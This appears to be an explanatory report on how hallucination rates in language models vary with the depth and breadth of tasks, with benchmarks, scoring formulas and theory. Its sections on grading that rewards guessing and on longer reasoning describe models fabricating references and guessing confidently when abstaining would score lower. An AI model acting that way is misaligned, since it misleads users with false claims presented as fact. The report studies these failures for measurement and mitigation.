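# How hallucination rates in language models vary with the depth and the breadth of a task

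## What depth, breadth and hallucination mean here

A language model generates text from patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. Some of the factual claims in that text are false or unsupported by the sources cited, and researchers call these hallucinations. How often they occur depends on the model and the subject, and perhaps also on the depth and breadth of the task.

Two requests illustrate what "shape" means. The first, an example from *DeepWideSearch* (2025), by Lan, Zhu and colleagues, asks for the best-selling electric car of whichever maker's sales grew fastest in August 2025. The answer is one name, but the model must identify the maker before it can look for the car, and if it gets the maker wrong, it will get the car wrong too. The second asks for forty papers on some topic, with the authors, year and main finding of each. Each paper may be easy to find, and a mistake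 about one doesn't affect the others, so the difficulty comes from the number of papers.

A common claim is that models are reliable on deep tasks, even when the chain is long, but start making things up on broad ones. Manus, a company that sells AI agents, writes in its product announcement *Wide Research* that AI "starts fabricating" by the eighth or ninth item of a research task, and gives thirty research papers as an example of such a task. The announcement contains no measurements. In its documentation, Manus attributes a threshold of eight to ten items to "research" without naming a study, but on the same page it describes items 10 to 20 as merely shorter and places the increase in errors at item 30 and beyond. On long chains, Manus only advises customers not to use its parallel tool for "deeply sequential" tasks, without claiming that models do such tasks well.

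The opposite generalisation also has defenders. A chapter of the mathematician Terence Tao's interview with Dwarkesh Patel is titled "AI makes papers richer and broader, but not deeper". Both generalisations could be true, because breadth in mathematical research differs from getting forty rows of a table right. Neither can be tested until its terms are defined.

### Kinds of error

Hallucination here means a claim that a model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the sources the model received or cites. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It compares a model's output with its training data and the user's input, so a model that repeats a falsehood from its training data has made a factual error but has not hallucinated. *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, also counts conflicts with established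 knowledge and even content that nobody can verify. The narrower definition has some merit, since repeating a bad source and inventing a fact call for different remedies. But auditors usually cannot inspect a commercial model's training data, so this report uses a definition they can apply by checking whether the claims are true and whether the sources support them.

Suppose, then, that she finds the following in the list:

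- Row 4 gives a real paper the wrong year. This is a hallucination of the plainest sort, a false claim about something that exists. *Configuration over content*, a conference abstract on AI-written medical reviews, has a category for such references: "real but degraded".
- Row 9 cites a paper that nobody wrote. This is a fabrication, a hallucination with no basis in any available source. Such entries do reach real papers: Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025 alone.
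- Row 15 names a real paper and credits it with a finding that the paper does not contain. This is a misattribution, and it remains one even if some other paper does report the finding.
- A paper that plainly belongs on the list is missing. This is an omission, an error of coverage and not a hallucination.
- Row 31 has "year not found" in the year column. This is an abstention. The user has learned less than she wanted, and nothing false.

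Misattribution is the kind of hallucination that a quick check misses, because the source exists and the link works. In *The Deep Research problem*, Evans traced a figure on phone market shares in an AI research agent's table back to the research firm behind it. The firm's numbers were 63% Android and 36% iOS, close to the reverse of those in the table.

Omission and abstention should each be counted separately from hallucination, because a model can fail a broad task without inventing anything. Anthropic describes asking for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A group of agents that divided up the work found the answers, while a single agent, searching slowly and in sequence, did not. Nothing in the account suggests that the single agent made names up.

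### Two axes

Depth is the number of steps that depend on one another and must be right to reach an answer. Breadth, which some papers call "width", is the number of separate items an answer must supply. Lan and colleagues sort existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in roughly this way, with width as the number of pieces of information to find and depth as the average number of search steps for each.

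Their scheme classes TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, as shallow and narrow. It classes HotpotQA the same way, although HotpotQA's questions are "multi-hop", meaning that the answer requires linking several pieces of evidence. GAIA, a set of harder problems for AI assistants, is deep and narrow. *WideSearch* (2025), by Wong, Wang and colleagues, is shallow and broad. Its tasks require large tables of facts that are individually easy to look up, such as every concert Taylor Swift gave on tour between 2010 and May 2025 (533 rows). Lan and colleagues built DeepWideSearch to cover tasks that are both deep and broad, and the averages below are theirs.

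| Type of task | Benchmark | Pieces of information in the answer | Steps to find the entity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia question | TriviaQA | 1 | about 1 |
| Short multi-hop question | HotpotQA | 1 | about 2 |
| One hidden answer | GAIA | 1 | 7.73 |
| Table filling | WideSearch | 450.67 | 1.24 |
| Deep and wide | DeepWideSearch | 414.10 | 4.21 |

Changing the electric-car question can move it to a different place in this table. If a user asks for the ten Chinese makers with the fastest-growing sales, and for the price and range of each maker's three best-selling new cars, the model has to describe thirty cars, and each description depends on having picked the right maker.

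The numbers help place tasks by depth and breadth, but they are unsuitable for arithmetic. A "piece of information" is one table cell, and the number of cells is rows multiplied by columns. The forty-paper list therefore has a breadth of 40 if one counts papers and 160 if one counts titles, authors, years and findings separately. "Steps" counts both reasoning steps and tool calls, such as searches and page visits. Lan and colleagues took the figure for GAIA from reference solutions but the one for WideSearch from three human raters. More importantly, a step need not depend on any other step, so ten searches for ten unrelated papers count as ten steps but have a depth of one.

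A question with many clues isn't necessarily deep either. One of the questions that Lan and colleagues borrow describes a Chinese athlete in a ball sport who was the first in his discipline to defend a major title, won several world championships, and became the first men's singles Olympic champion under new rules. All the clues describe the badminton player Lin Dan, and a model can guess his name from one clue and check the others in any order. *Demystifying deep search* (2025) distinguishes this kind of question from a true multi-hop question, in which the agent must discover a sequence of evidence and combine it. A set of constraints only narrows the candidates until one is left.

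Wong and colleagues divide the broad task of filling in a table into finding the complete set of entities and filling in the attributes of each. To list the minimum grades for a master's degree in civil engineering at the Ivy League and Australia's Group of Eight, for example, a model must first identify the sixteen universities and then look up each one's requirement. *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* (2026) places the difficulty of such tasks in the first step, because filtering takes little effort once a list exists. The sixteen universities are easy to identify because both groups publish their membership. There is no such list for "papers on this topic", and a model that cannot complete the set must either leave rows out or pad the table.

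### Reasoning length, answer length and source material

How long a model thinks is a poor measure of a task's depth, because models can differ widely on the same questions. In *Wikidata Search Traces* (2026), two models answered the same multi-hop questions through the same harness, the software that runs a model and carries out its searches. Qwen3.8-27B used a median of 298,059 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per question, and gpt-6-luna used 75,255. The number of searches is an even worse measure. With similar token use, gpt-6-luna made 15,575 database calls per multi-hop run through the harness and 13 as an ordinary agent. Part of the explanation, according to *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for searches that start from images, is that a model may already know some of the steps from training, and one search can return several pieces of evidence.

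Breadth is most often confused with the length of the answer or the amount of text the model has to read. A model can stretch a one-word answer over a page without making the task any broader. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) varied the source material from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens while the models answered single questions, so it tested the effect of more reading at constant breadth. The breadth of a topic is also different from the breadth of a task. *Configuration over content* compared prompts about a whole national population with type 2 diabetes, a subgroup, and a narrow age band within that subgroup, but let the model decide how many references to give.

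Manus' explanation of its threshold combines several of these. Manus mainly blames the context window, the text a model can process at once, filling up with material about earlier items. It adds that models train mostly on short exchanges and so finish long answers too quickly. The first hypothesis concerns the amount of source material, and the second concerns answer length. If the first is correct, a single question about a very long document should cause trouble too, and nine items with short sources should cause little. Comparing only short lists with long ones cannot separate these effects.

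### Scoring an answer

Calculating a hallucination rate requires a unit to count. The usual method splits an answer into atomic claims, the smallest statements that someone can check on their own. Suppose a row of the list reads, "A and B (2021) found that access to a search engine halved errors on medical questions." It contains at least four claims: that A and B wrote such a paper, that it appeared in 2021, that it tested medical questions, and that search access halved the errors. If only the year is wrong, a quarter of these claims are false, but if the unit is the row, the whole row counts as false.

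Checking is partly mechanical. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, look up each reference in two scholarly databases, Crossref and Semantic Scholar, and score the candidates they find:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

In the formula, t, a, y and v measure how well the title, authors, year and venue match, on a scale from 0 to 1. A reference that scores 0.85 or more is labelled Existing, one from 0.60 up to 0.85 is Unresolved, and anything lower is Fabricated. A reference with a perfect title, authors and venue but a year that is off by five scores exactly 0.85 and passes. The method tests for invented papers, so row 4 would pass. When the researchers checked 35 Unresolved references by hand, they found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, and they could not resolve the other 15. The formula also doesn't check whether a paper's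 findings are reported correctly. For that, a person or a second model has to open the paper and compare, and automated judges also make errors.

Now score one answer by hand. The task requires 40 papers, the model gives 30, and 27 of those are correct in every field.

- The per-item error rate is 3/30, or 10%.
- Precision, the share of stated items that are correct, is 27/30, or 90%.
- Recall, the share of required items that the model correctly stated, is 27/40, or 67.5%.
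- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.90 × 0.675 / (0.90 + 0.675), or about 77%.
- The task counts as failed. Under the rule of Wong and colleagues, a single omission, error or surplus entry is enough for that.

The share of omissions also depends on how we classify the three bad rows. The model left out 10 of the 40 required papers if the rows are garbled versions of them, and 13 if the rows are inventions.

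The unit of counting matters just as much. If each of the three bad rows has one wrong field out of four, then 3 of 120 fields are wrong, and the same answer has an error rate of 10% by row but 2.5% by field. Lan and colleagues report F1 by row and by cell, and they call a cell an "item".

Two other answers to the same request make the measures come apart further:

| Answer | Given | Correct | Wrong | Per-item error rate | Recall | F1 |
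|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer above | 30 | 27 | 3 | 10% | 67.5% | 77% |
| A full list | 40 | 36 | 4 | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| A cautious list | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 25% | 40% |

All three lists fail the task. The full list contains the most hallucinations, though it is arguably the most useful. The cautious one contains none but leaves out three quarters of what the user asked for.

A sentence like "the hallucination rate is 10%" is ambiguous unless the writer names the measure, and the choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Bang and colleagues put short factual questions to thirteen models and report the share of wrong answers among the questions each model did not refuse. On that measure, Claude 3 Haiku (51.3%) does worse than GPT-4o (45.2%). But Claude 3 Haiku refused about 64% of the questions and GPT-4o only about 4%, so as a share of all questions, wrong answers come to roughly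 19% for Claude 3 Haiku and 43% for GPT-4o.

Other studies use different denominators. The "fabrication rate" in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* is the share of trick questions, about things that do not exist, that a model answers anyway. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) count per cited web address. They find that 3–13% of addresses, depending on the system, have no archive record and probably never existed, while 5–18% fail to open. Only the first figure measures fabrication, because some of the addresses that fail to open used to work.

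In these terms, Manus' claim is that the per-item error rate rises after about the eighth item. A high number of errors in a long list would not establish that, because forty items offer more chances for error than five, even at a constant rate. The same distinction applies to reasoning models, which generate long stretches of text before they answer. An interviewee in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) expects them to hallucinate more because they "take more swings at the plate". That is a reason to expect more errors in total, but not necessarily a higher error rate.

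## What probability and learning theory predict

Suppose that a model gets each unit of work wrong with probability p, and that an error in one unit makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. In a deep task the unit is a step, and in a broad task it is an item. The probability that a chain of d steps is right throughout is then

(1 − p)^d

The same formula, (1 − p)^b, gives the probability that every item in a list of b items is right. The table uses p = 1%. Its last row covers a list with about as many items as an average WideSearch table has cells.

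| Units | Chain or list with no error | Chains that end in a wrong answer | Wrong items per list, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 63% | 1 |
| 450 | 1% | 99% | 4.5 |

An error does more damage in a chain of steps than in a list, because one wrong step makes the chain's final answer wrong, while one wrong item leaves the rest of the list unaffected. If each step or item has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 63% of 100-step chains end in a wrong answer, and a 100-item list has one wrong item on average.

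A constant error rate could therefore explain why people who check long lists nearly always find something wrong, but it gives no reason to think that chains are safer. The share of stated answers that are wrong is much lower for the lists (1%) than for the chains (63%). The chain has fewer errors only because it states one answer.

Some tasks combine depth and breadth, such as a request for ten car makers and three cars from each. For each car, the model has to choose the maker and then the car. If it has a 1% chance of error at each step, each car is right about 98% of the time, and on average 0.6 of the thirty cars are wrong. About half of those errors come three at a time, because a wrong maker makes all three of its cars wrong.

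### What could change the error rate

The calculations so far hold p constant. The common claim is true only if p is lower in chains than in lists, or if p grows with the number of items.

One possible advantage of chains is that a later step can expose an earlier error. For example, if the model picks a carmaker that sells no electric cars, the next search finds nothing, and the model can go back. If the error rate is 10% per step, ten steps all succeed 35% of the time. If the model catches and corrects four in five of those errors, the effective error rate falls to 2% per step, and all ten steps succeed 82% of the time. An error in one row of a list usually isn't exposed by the next, since a wrong year in row 4 doesn't affect row 5. The model can still compare each row with a source, and correcting four in five errors that way helps the list just as much.

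A model can also carry an error forward by building on a false intermediate result. Under the formula, a single uncorrected error is enough to make the final answer wrong, so the errors that follow from it do not lower the predicted accuracy further. Carrying errors forward does add false statements to the written reasoning, and it makes recovery less likely.

In lists, the later items tend to be rarer. Someone who lists papers on a topic usually starts with the famous ones, then moves on to rarely cited ones. Suppose a model's error rate is 1% for the first 10 items, 5% for the next 40 and 20% for the next 50. The average error rate is then 1% for a list of 10, 4.2% for a list of 50 and 12.1% for a list of 100. It rises about twelvefold because the longer list includes rarer items, not because its length makes any item harder. The model would still be wrong 20% of the time if a user asked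 only about the eightieth paper.

### Why models get unfamiliar facts wrong

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an influential theoretical account of such errors. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). Both versions begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. This produces a base model, which assigns a probability to every possible text. The researchers ask how much of that probability must fall on falsehoods even if every training document is true.

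They answer by showing that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognising them. Divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and write |V| and |E| for the sizes of the sets. Then set a test in which half the examples are valid texts, in the proportions of the training distribution, and half are random picks from E. Any base model can serve as a classifier on this test: count a text as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. If m is the share of the test that this classifier gets wrong, and err is the share of the model's own output that is false, then

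err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. In the version of the theorem with prompts, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the term is about half a percentage point.

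The factor of 2 comes from the two ways the classifier can fail the test. If it accepts a false text, the model gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice the text's weight in the test. If it rejects a valid text, the argument relies on calibration. A calibrated model gives the texts below the 1/|E| threshold the same total probability they have in the training distribution. Valid texts can account for only a little of that total, because each has a probability below 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

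A base model should therefore make few errors where a pattern separates valid texts from invalid ones, as in spelling. It should make many where there is no pattern, as in birthdays. For facts of the second kind, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate s, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the training data. With N training examples, and with a probability of at least 99%,

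err ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. Their example is that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This ignores the correction terms. With a hundred million examples and perfect calibration, the bound is 18%. With ten thousand examples, the third term alone exceeds 90 percentage points, and the bound is empty.

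The singleton rate estimates how much the training data left out, not how much a model forgets of what it saw only once. Suppose that, of ten training sentences that state birthdays, five give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other two each give a different obscure person's. The singleton rate is 2/10, and by an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing, about a fifth of further such sentences would be about people who haven't come up yet. The errors are about those people. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a model that remembers every fact it has seen, even once. For facts it hasn't seen, the model abstains as often as the training distribution does and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is close to the lower bound, so the bound is nearly as strong as it could be.

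### What the theorems assume

The singleton bound assumes that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the training data has no errors, and that users' questions follow the same distribution as those in training. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in most cases where these assumptions fail.

The more important limitation is δ. Next-word training pushes a base model towards calibration, but later training can move it away, and the bound may then be too weak to be informative. Kalai and colleagues write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. They give the example of a system that answers from a database and a calculator, says "I don't know" to everything else, and so never hallucinates. *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI's summary for general readers, also points out that models can abstain.

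One of the theorems does not require calibration and covers multiple-choice questions with one right answer and no option to abstain. With C choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same type could achieve. Kalai and colleagues apply it to an old kind of model that sees only the previous two words. Such a model cannot distinguish a sentence in which "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" from one in which it should continue with "his mind", so it must be wrong at least half the time on such a pair.

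None of these formulas contains a term for depth or breadth. Kalai and colleagues suggest treating an open-ended answer with one or more falsehoods as a single error. For the forty-paper list, err would then be the share of lists with at least one mistake, not the per-item error rate. The connection to breadth is an inference. If longer lists reach facts that are rare in the training data or missing from it, the average error rate should rise, as in the illustration with 100 items. The singleton bound also describes closed-book answers, which come from training alone, whereas a search agent can look up a paper not mentioned in its training data.

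The theory suggests why some chains might go better than some lists. A step in a calculation follows a rule that a model can learn, while a row in a table is often an arbitrary fact. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, went through the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The electric-car question lacks this advantage because it is a chain of facts to look up. Comparing long proofs with long bibliographies therefore changes the content of the task as well as its depth and breadth.

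### Objections and awkward evidence

Lists of papers are the standard example of a broad task, but they fit the singleton account poorly, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers publicise their work on home pages, CVs and publication servers, so a typical reference should appear many times in the training data. The singleton rate should therefore be low, yet references are a well-known source of hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model itself could be the cause, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. They may well be right, but then rarity is not the main explanation for the hallucinations that people complain about most.

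Other evidence also counts against rarity as the only explanation. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) looked for the origins of models' false statements in training text. Most of the developers had not published their training data, so the researchers searched public collections that the models had probably learned from. When models named the wrong university for a US senator, the right one was often in the text. When models invented software packages, up to 72% of the invented names themselves, depending on the model, were in the text, sometimes as the name of a private file or of a function inside another package.

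Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, question the role of calibration. They use Kalai and Vempala's earlier framework, which has no prompts, and measure what they call innovation, the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and that more training data alone does not remove the problem. This refines the original theory more than it contradicts it.

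The proof relies on the strong assumption that all statements absent from the training data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for strangers' birthdays but false for arithmetic, because a model can work out sums it has never seen. The result therefore applies better to lists of arbitrary facts than to chains of inference.

Related work proves a trade-off between "consistency" and "breadth". Kalai and colleagues summarise the result as showing that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. "Breadth" here means everything a model can output, and the proofs don't cover how many items one answer should contain.

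### Grading that rewards guessing

Later stages of training reduce hallucinations but do not eliminate them. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of what remains to the way developers test models. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore has a higher expected score however unsure the model is, even for a model with search when the search doesn't settle the question. In the 2025 version of their paper, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading, while the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting ignorance.

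A penalty changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing pays only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1, 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the penalty in the question. They tried stated scoring rules on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, with two OpenAI models:

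| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None about scoring | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | None about scoring | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini | Never abstain | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

Without instructions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes nearly four times as many errors. With a one-sentence instruction never to abstain, GPT-5-mini becomes the more accurate model, but it also hallucinates on 76.7% of questions, up from 20.8%. On balance, only about one in ten of its additional answers was right.

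The paper also tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary grading, the remedy reduced errors but also lowered all four models' accuracy, which would give a developer who cares about leaderboards a reason to leave it out. When the question included the scoring rule, the remedy improved the scores. Stating the rule did not make the models cautious enough on their own, because with error penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, which is worse than never answering.

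Arithmetic shows that guessing maximises a right-or-wrong score, but the claim that such scores cause today's hallucinations is a hypothesis about how companies train and select models. The experiment makes this hypothesis plausible by showing that ordinary grading would discourage a useful remedy, but it does not trace any model's errors to a leaderboard. Kalai and colleagues also concede that ordinary users rarely state a penalty for wrong answers, so tests that leave it out are closer to real use.

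### Asking for a fixed number of items

Measures for lists create similar incentives. Under the all-or-nothing rule for WideSearch, a table fails whether a cell is blank or invented, so guessing can't lower the score. F1 is more lenient, but adding a row still raises the expected F1 whenever the row's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. The earlier answer, with 30 rows given, 27 of them correct, and 40 required, has an F1 of 77%, so adding any row with a better than 39% chance of being right raises its expected score. If the model adds ten rows that are each 40% likely to be right, it can expect four more correct rows and six more wrong ones. F1 then rises only from 77.1% to 77.5%, while the number of wrong rows triples from 3 to 9.

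A request for exactly forty papers may set the same kind of test. Nine invented entries are harder to notice than a list that stops at 31, because someone has to check them. If training has rewarded models for complete answers, the requested number could push a model to guess once it runs out of papers it can recall or find. This is an inference, because Kalai and colleagues make their argument about single questions, not lists of a fixed length.

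One task in the *HALOGEN* benchmark comes close to testing it. Ravichander and colleagues asked 14 models, the newest from 2024, for more items than exist, such as two continents whose names contain the letter "v". The prompt allowed the models to reply "no response", but they gave a list anyway in 33% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. GPT-4 did so in 39%, and 65% of the items in those lists were wrong. In another task, the models chose how many items to list, and 63% of GPT-4's items were also wrong. The tasks use different questions, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that asking for a fixed number of items may not have caused most of the errors.

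### Observations that would separate the explanations

A researcher can measure p by giving the model each step of a chain separately, with the correct inputs. The formula then predicts how often the whole chain should succeed. A success rate above the prediction would suggest that the model catches errors along the way, while a rate below it would mean that steps become harder within a chain, for instance because the model has more text to keep track of. If false statements become more frequent after the first wrong step, earlier errors are leading to later ones.

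For lists, the explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What a researcher should see |
|---|---|
| Constant error rate | The per-item error rate stays level as the list grows, and only the number of errors rises. |
| Rarer items | The per-item error rate rises, but each item is as error-prone alone as in the list. If the researcher changes the order, the errors move with the items. |
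| Length itself | The same item goes wrong more often late in a long list than it does alone or near the top. |
| Pressure to reach a number | Permission to stop early or leave blanks reduces errors and increases omissions and abstentions. |

More than one of these effects could be present in the same list. The point where errors start to increase would also help tell them apart. If rarity or a fixed number is responsible, that point should depend on the topic, because some topics have five well-known papers and others have fifty. If errors increase at the eighth or ninth item on every topic, as Manus claims, the length of the list is the more likely cause.

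## Experiments that lengthen the reasoning

A chain of reasoning can get longer in two ways. A user can let a model think for longer about the same question, which does not make the task deeper. For example, "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" requires one fact whether the model uses 300 tokens or 3,000. A researcher can also set a task with more steps that depend on one another, such as keeping a running total of 100 numbers, which takes 100 additions. The claim that models are reliable on long chains could refer to either kind of length, and the experimental results differ between the two.

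### Longer thinking about one question

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, gave 14 reasoning models more time to think about closed-book questions. The models included GPT-5, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and several small open ones. The questions were 800 from SimpleQA, 600 from FACTS Parametric and all 824 from FRAMES. The FACTS Parametric questions resemble ordinary search queries ("highest hockey stadium in india"), while the FRAMES questions are multi-hop, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

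The researchers lengthened the reasoning in different ways for different models. OpenAI's models and Grok-3 mini have a setting for reasoning effort, and Gemini and Claude accept a budget of thinking tokens. The DeepSeek and Qwen models have neither, so the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model would have stopped reasoning, up to twelve times.

Most of the models were told to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". This instruction was left out for GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 because it made them abstain on more than 80% of questions. Another model graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and it disagreed with human graders on 2 of 300 answers. The study's "hallucination ratio" is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, so a model can lower it by abstaining.

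Accuracy mostly stayed the same when models reasoned for longer. For example, o4-mini generated more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low effort but got about as many questions right. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percentage points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, and nothing more at high effort. Gemini 2.5 gained over 6 points on SimpleQA as its reasoning budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, partly because the smallest budget cut its reasoning off before it had finished.

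Wrong answers changed more, and not always in the same direction. The table gives some of the changes on SimpleQA:

| Model | Increase in thinking | Change in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | more than 8 times | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | 300 to 3,300 tokens | more than +15 points |
| o3-mini | more than 8 times | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | more than 8 times | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | low to high effort | −4.4 points |
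| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 530 to 1,580 tokens | more than −12 points |

### Answering instead of abstaining

Zhao and colleagues traced the extra errors by looking at questions that a model got wrong at one level of thinking but not at the other. When gpt-oss-20b thought for longer, 95% of its new errors on SimpleQA, and over 85% on the other two sets, were on questions it had previously declined to answer. When longer thinking reduced errors, it was mostly because the model declined to answer more often. Of the errors that Grok-3 mini avoided on SimpleQA by thinking longer, 93.1% became abstentions and the rest became correct answers. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, 88.8% became abstentions.

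Longer thinking therefore mainly changed whether a model answered and had little effect on whether it knew the answer. Training that rewards guessing could explain why most of the affected models answered more often, but the study did not test this explanation.

The reasoning of gpt-oss-20b suggests how a model gets from doubt to a wrong answer. On one question, it first guessed that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005", then generated supporting details it could not check, and ended up "fairly sure". Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. As further evidence, they report that the wrong answer first appears 17% of the way through the reasoning at high effort, compared with 46% at low effort. But these percentages depend on the length of the reasoning. If the high-effort reasoning is eight times as long, the wrong answer first appears after about three times as many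 tokens. The model therefore generates much more text after first mentioning the answer, but does not settle on it sooner.

Turning thinking on has a different effect from extending it. The researchers compared the lowest level of thinking with little or no thinking, again on SimpleQA. The last column shows wrong answers as a share of all answers given.

| Model | Thinking | Right | Wrong | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
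|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55% |
| GPT-5 | on | 41.4% | 14.9% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 15.0% | 82.4% | 85% |
| GPT-5 mini | on | 22.1% | 40.6% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | on | 22.4% | 48.1% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | on | 25.9% | 46.3% | 64% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 95% |
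| Qwen3-8B | on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 90% |

GPT-5 improved on every measure after an average of only 477 tokens of thinking. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave many more wrong answers with thinking but also many more right ones, so the share of its answers that were right stayed about the same. Qwen3-8B got almost no questions right in either mode, and the main change with thinking was that it declined to answer more often.

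### Whether thinking can add facts

Zhao and colleagues give a theoretical reason for the plateau. Let A be the correct answer to a question, M the trained model, T everything the model generates while thinking, and R its final response. Mutual information, written I(A; M), measures how much knowing M reduces uncertainty about A. With no outside source, the thinking comes only from the model, and the response comes only from the thinking and the question, so for any given question

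I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

However long the model thinks, its response cannot carry more information about the answer than the trained model already contained. If there are m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate, with abstentions counted as errors:

P(not correct) ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + log 2)/log m

If the model has no information about a birthday, m is 365 and the bound is 88%. The bound is loose, since a random guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but it doesn't fall with more thinking. The bound alone doesn't show that a model will hallucinate, because a model that always abstains satisfies it without stating anything false.

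A model that answers at once may be far below the ceiling on what thinking can achieve. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found that reasoning helps models recall stored facts that they otherwise almost never produce, even for single-step questions. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has encoded from those it has not. In models trained to think, including versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 3, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts and 5–15% of the others. The second figure may include lucky guesses and inferences from related facts.

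More thinking doesn't add to the facts a model has stored, but it can help the model retrieve them. The type of thinking matters too. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) concludes from tests on four reasoning models that they do not reason their best on recall questions by default, and proposes training them to do so. Thinking can also introduce errors. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026), Qwen3 models answered some TriviaQA questions correctly without thinking but wrongly with it. The paper attributes such errors to confusion between entities and to unsupported associations that build up during the thinking.

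### Whether reasoning models hallucinate more

Much of the worry about reasoning models goes back to test results that OpenAI published with o3 and o4-mini in 2025. The *o3 and o4 mini system card* reports hallucination rates on PersonQA, a set of questions about people based on public facts. The rates were 16% for the older reasoning model o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini.

OpenAI describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but the accuracy and hallucination rates that Willison (2025) reproduces do not add up to 100% for any of the models. The rates are therefore probably shares of all questions, and the last two columns below are based on that assumption.

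| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% |

On this reading, o3 answered far more questions than o1 and got more right and more wrong. With o1's error rate per answered question, o3 would have been wrong on about 23% of all questions. Answering more often therefore accounts for about 7 of the 17 additional percentage points. The other 10 do not necessarily mean that o3 knew less, because the questions on which o1 abstained were probably harder. In a passage that Willison quotes, OpenAI says the result for o4-mini was expected because smaller models have less world knowledge. None of this isolates the effect of reasoning, because o1 was a reasoning model too.

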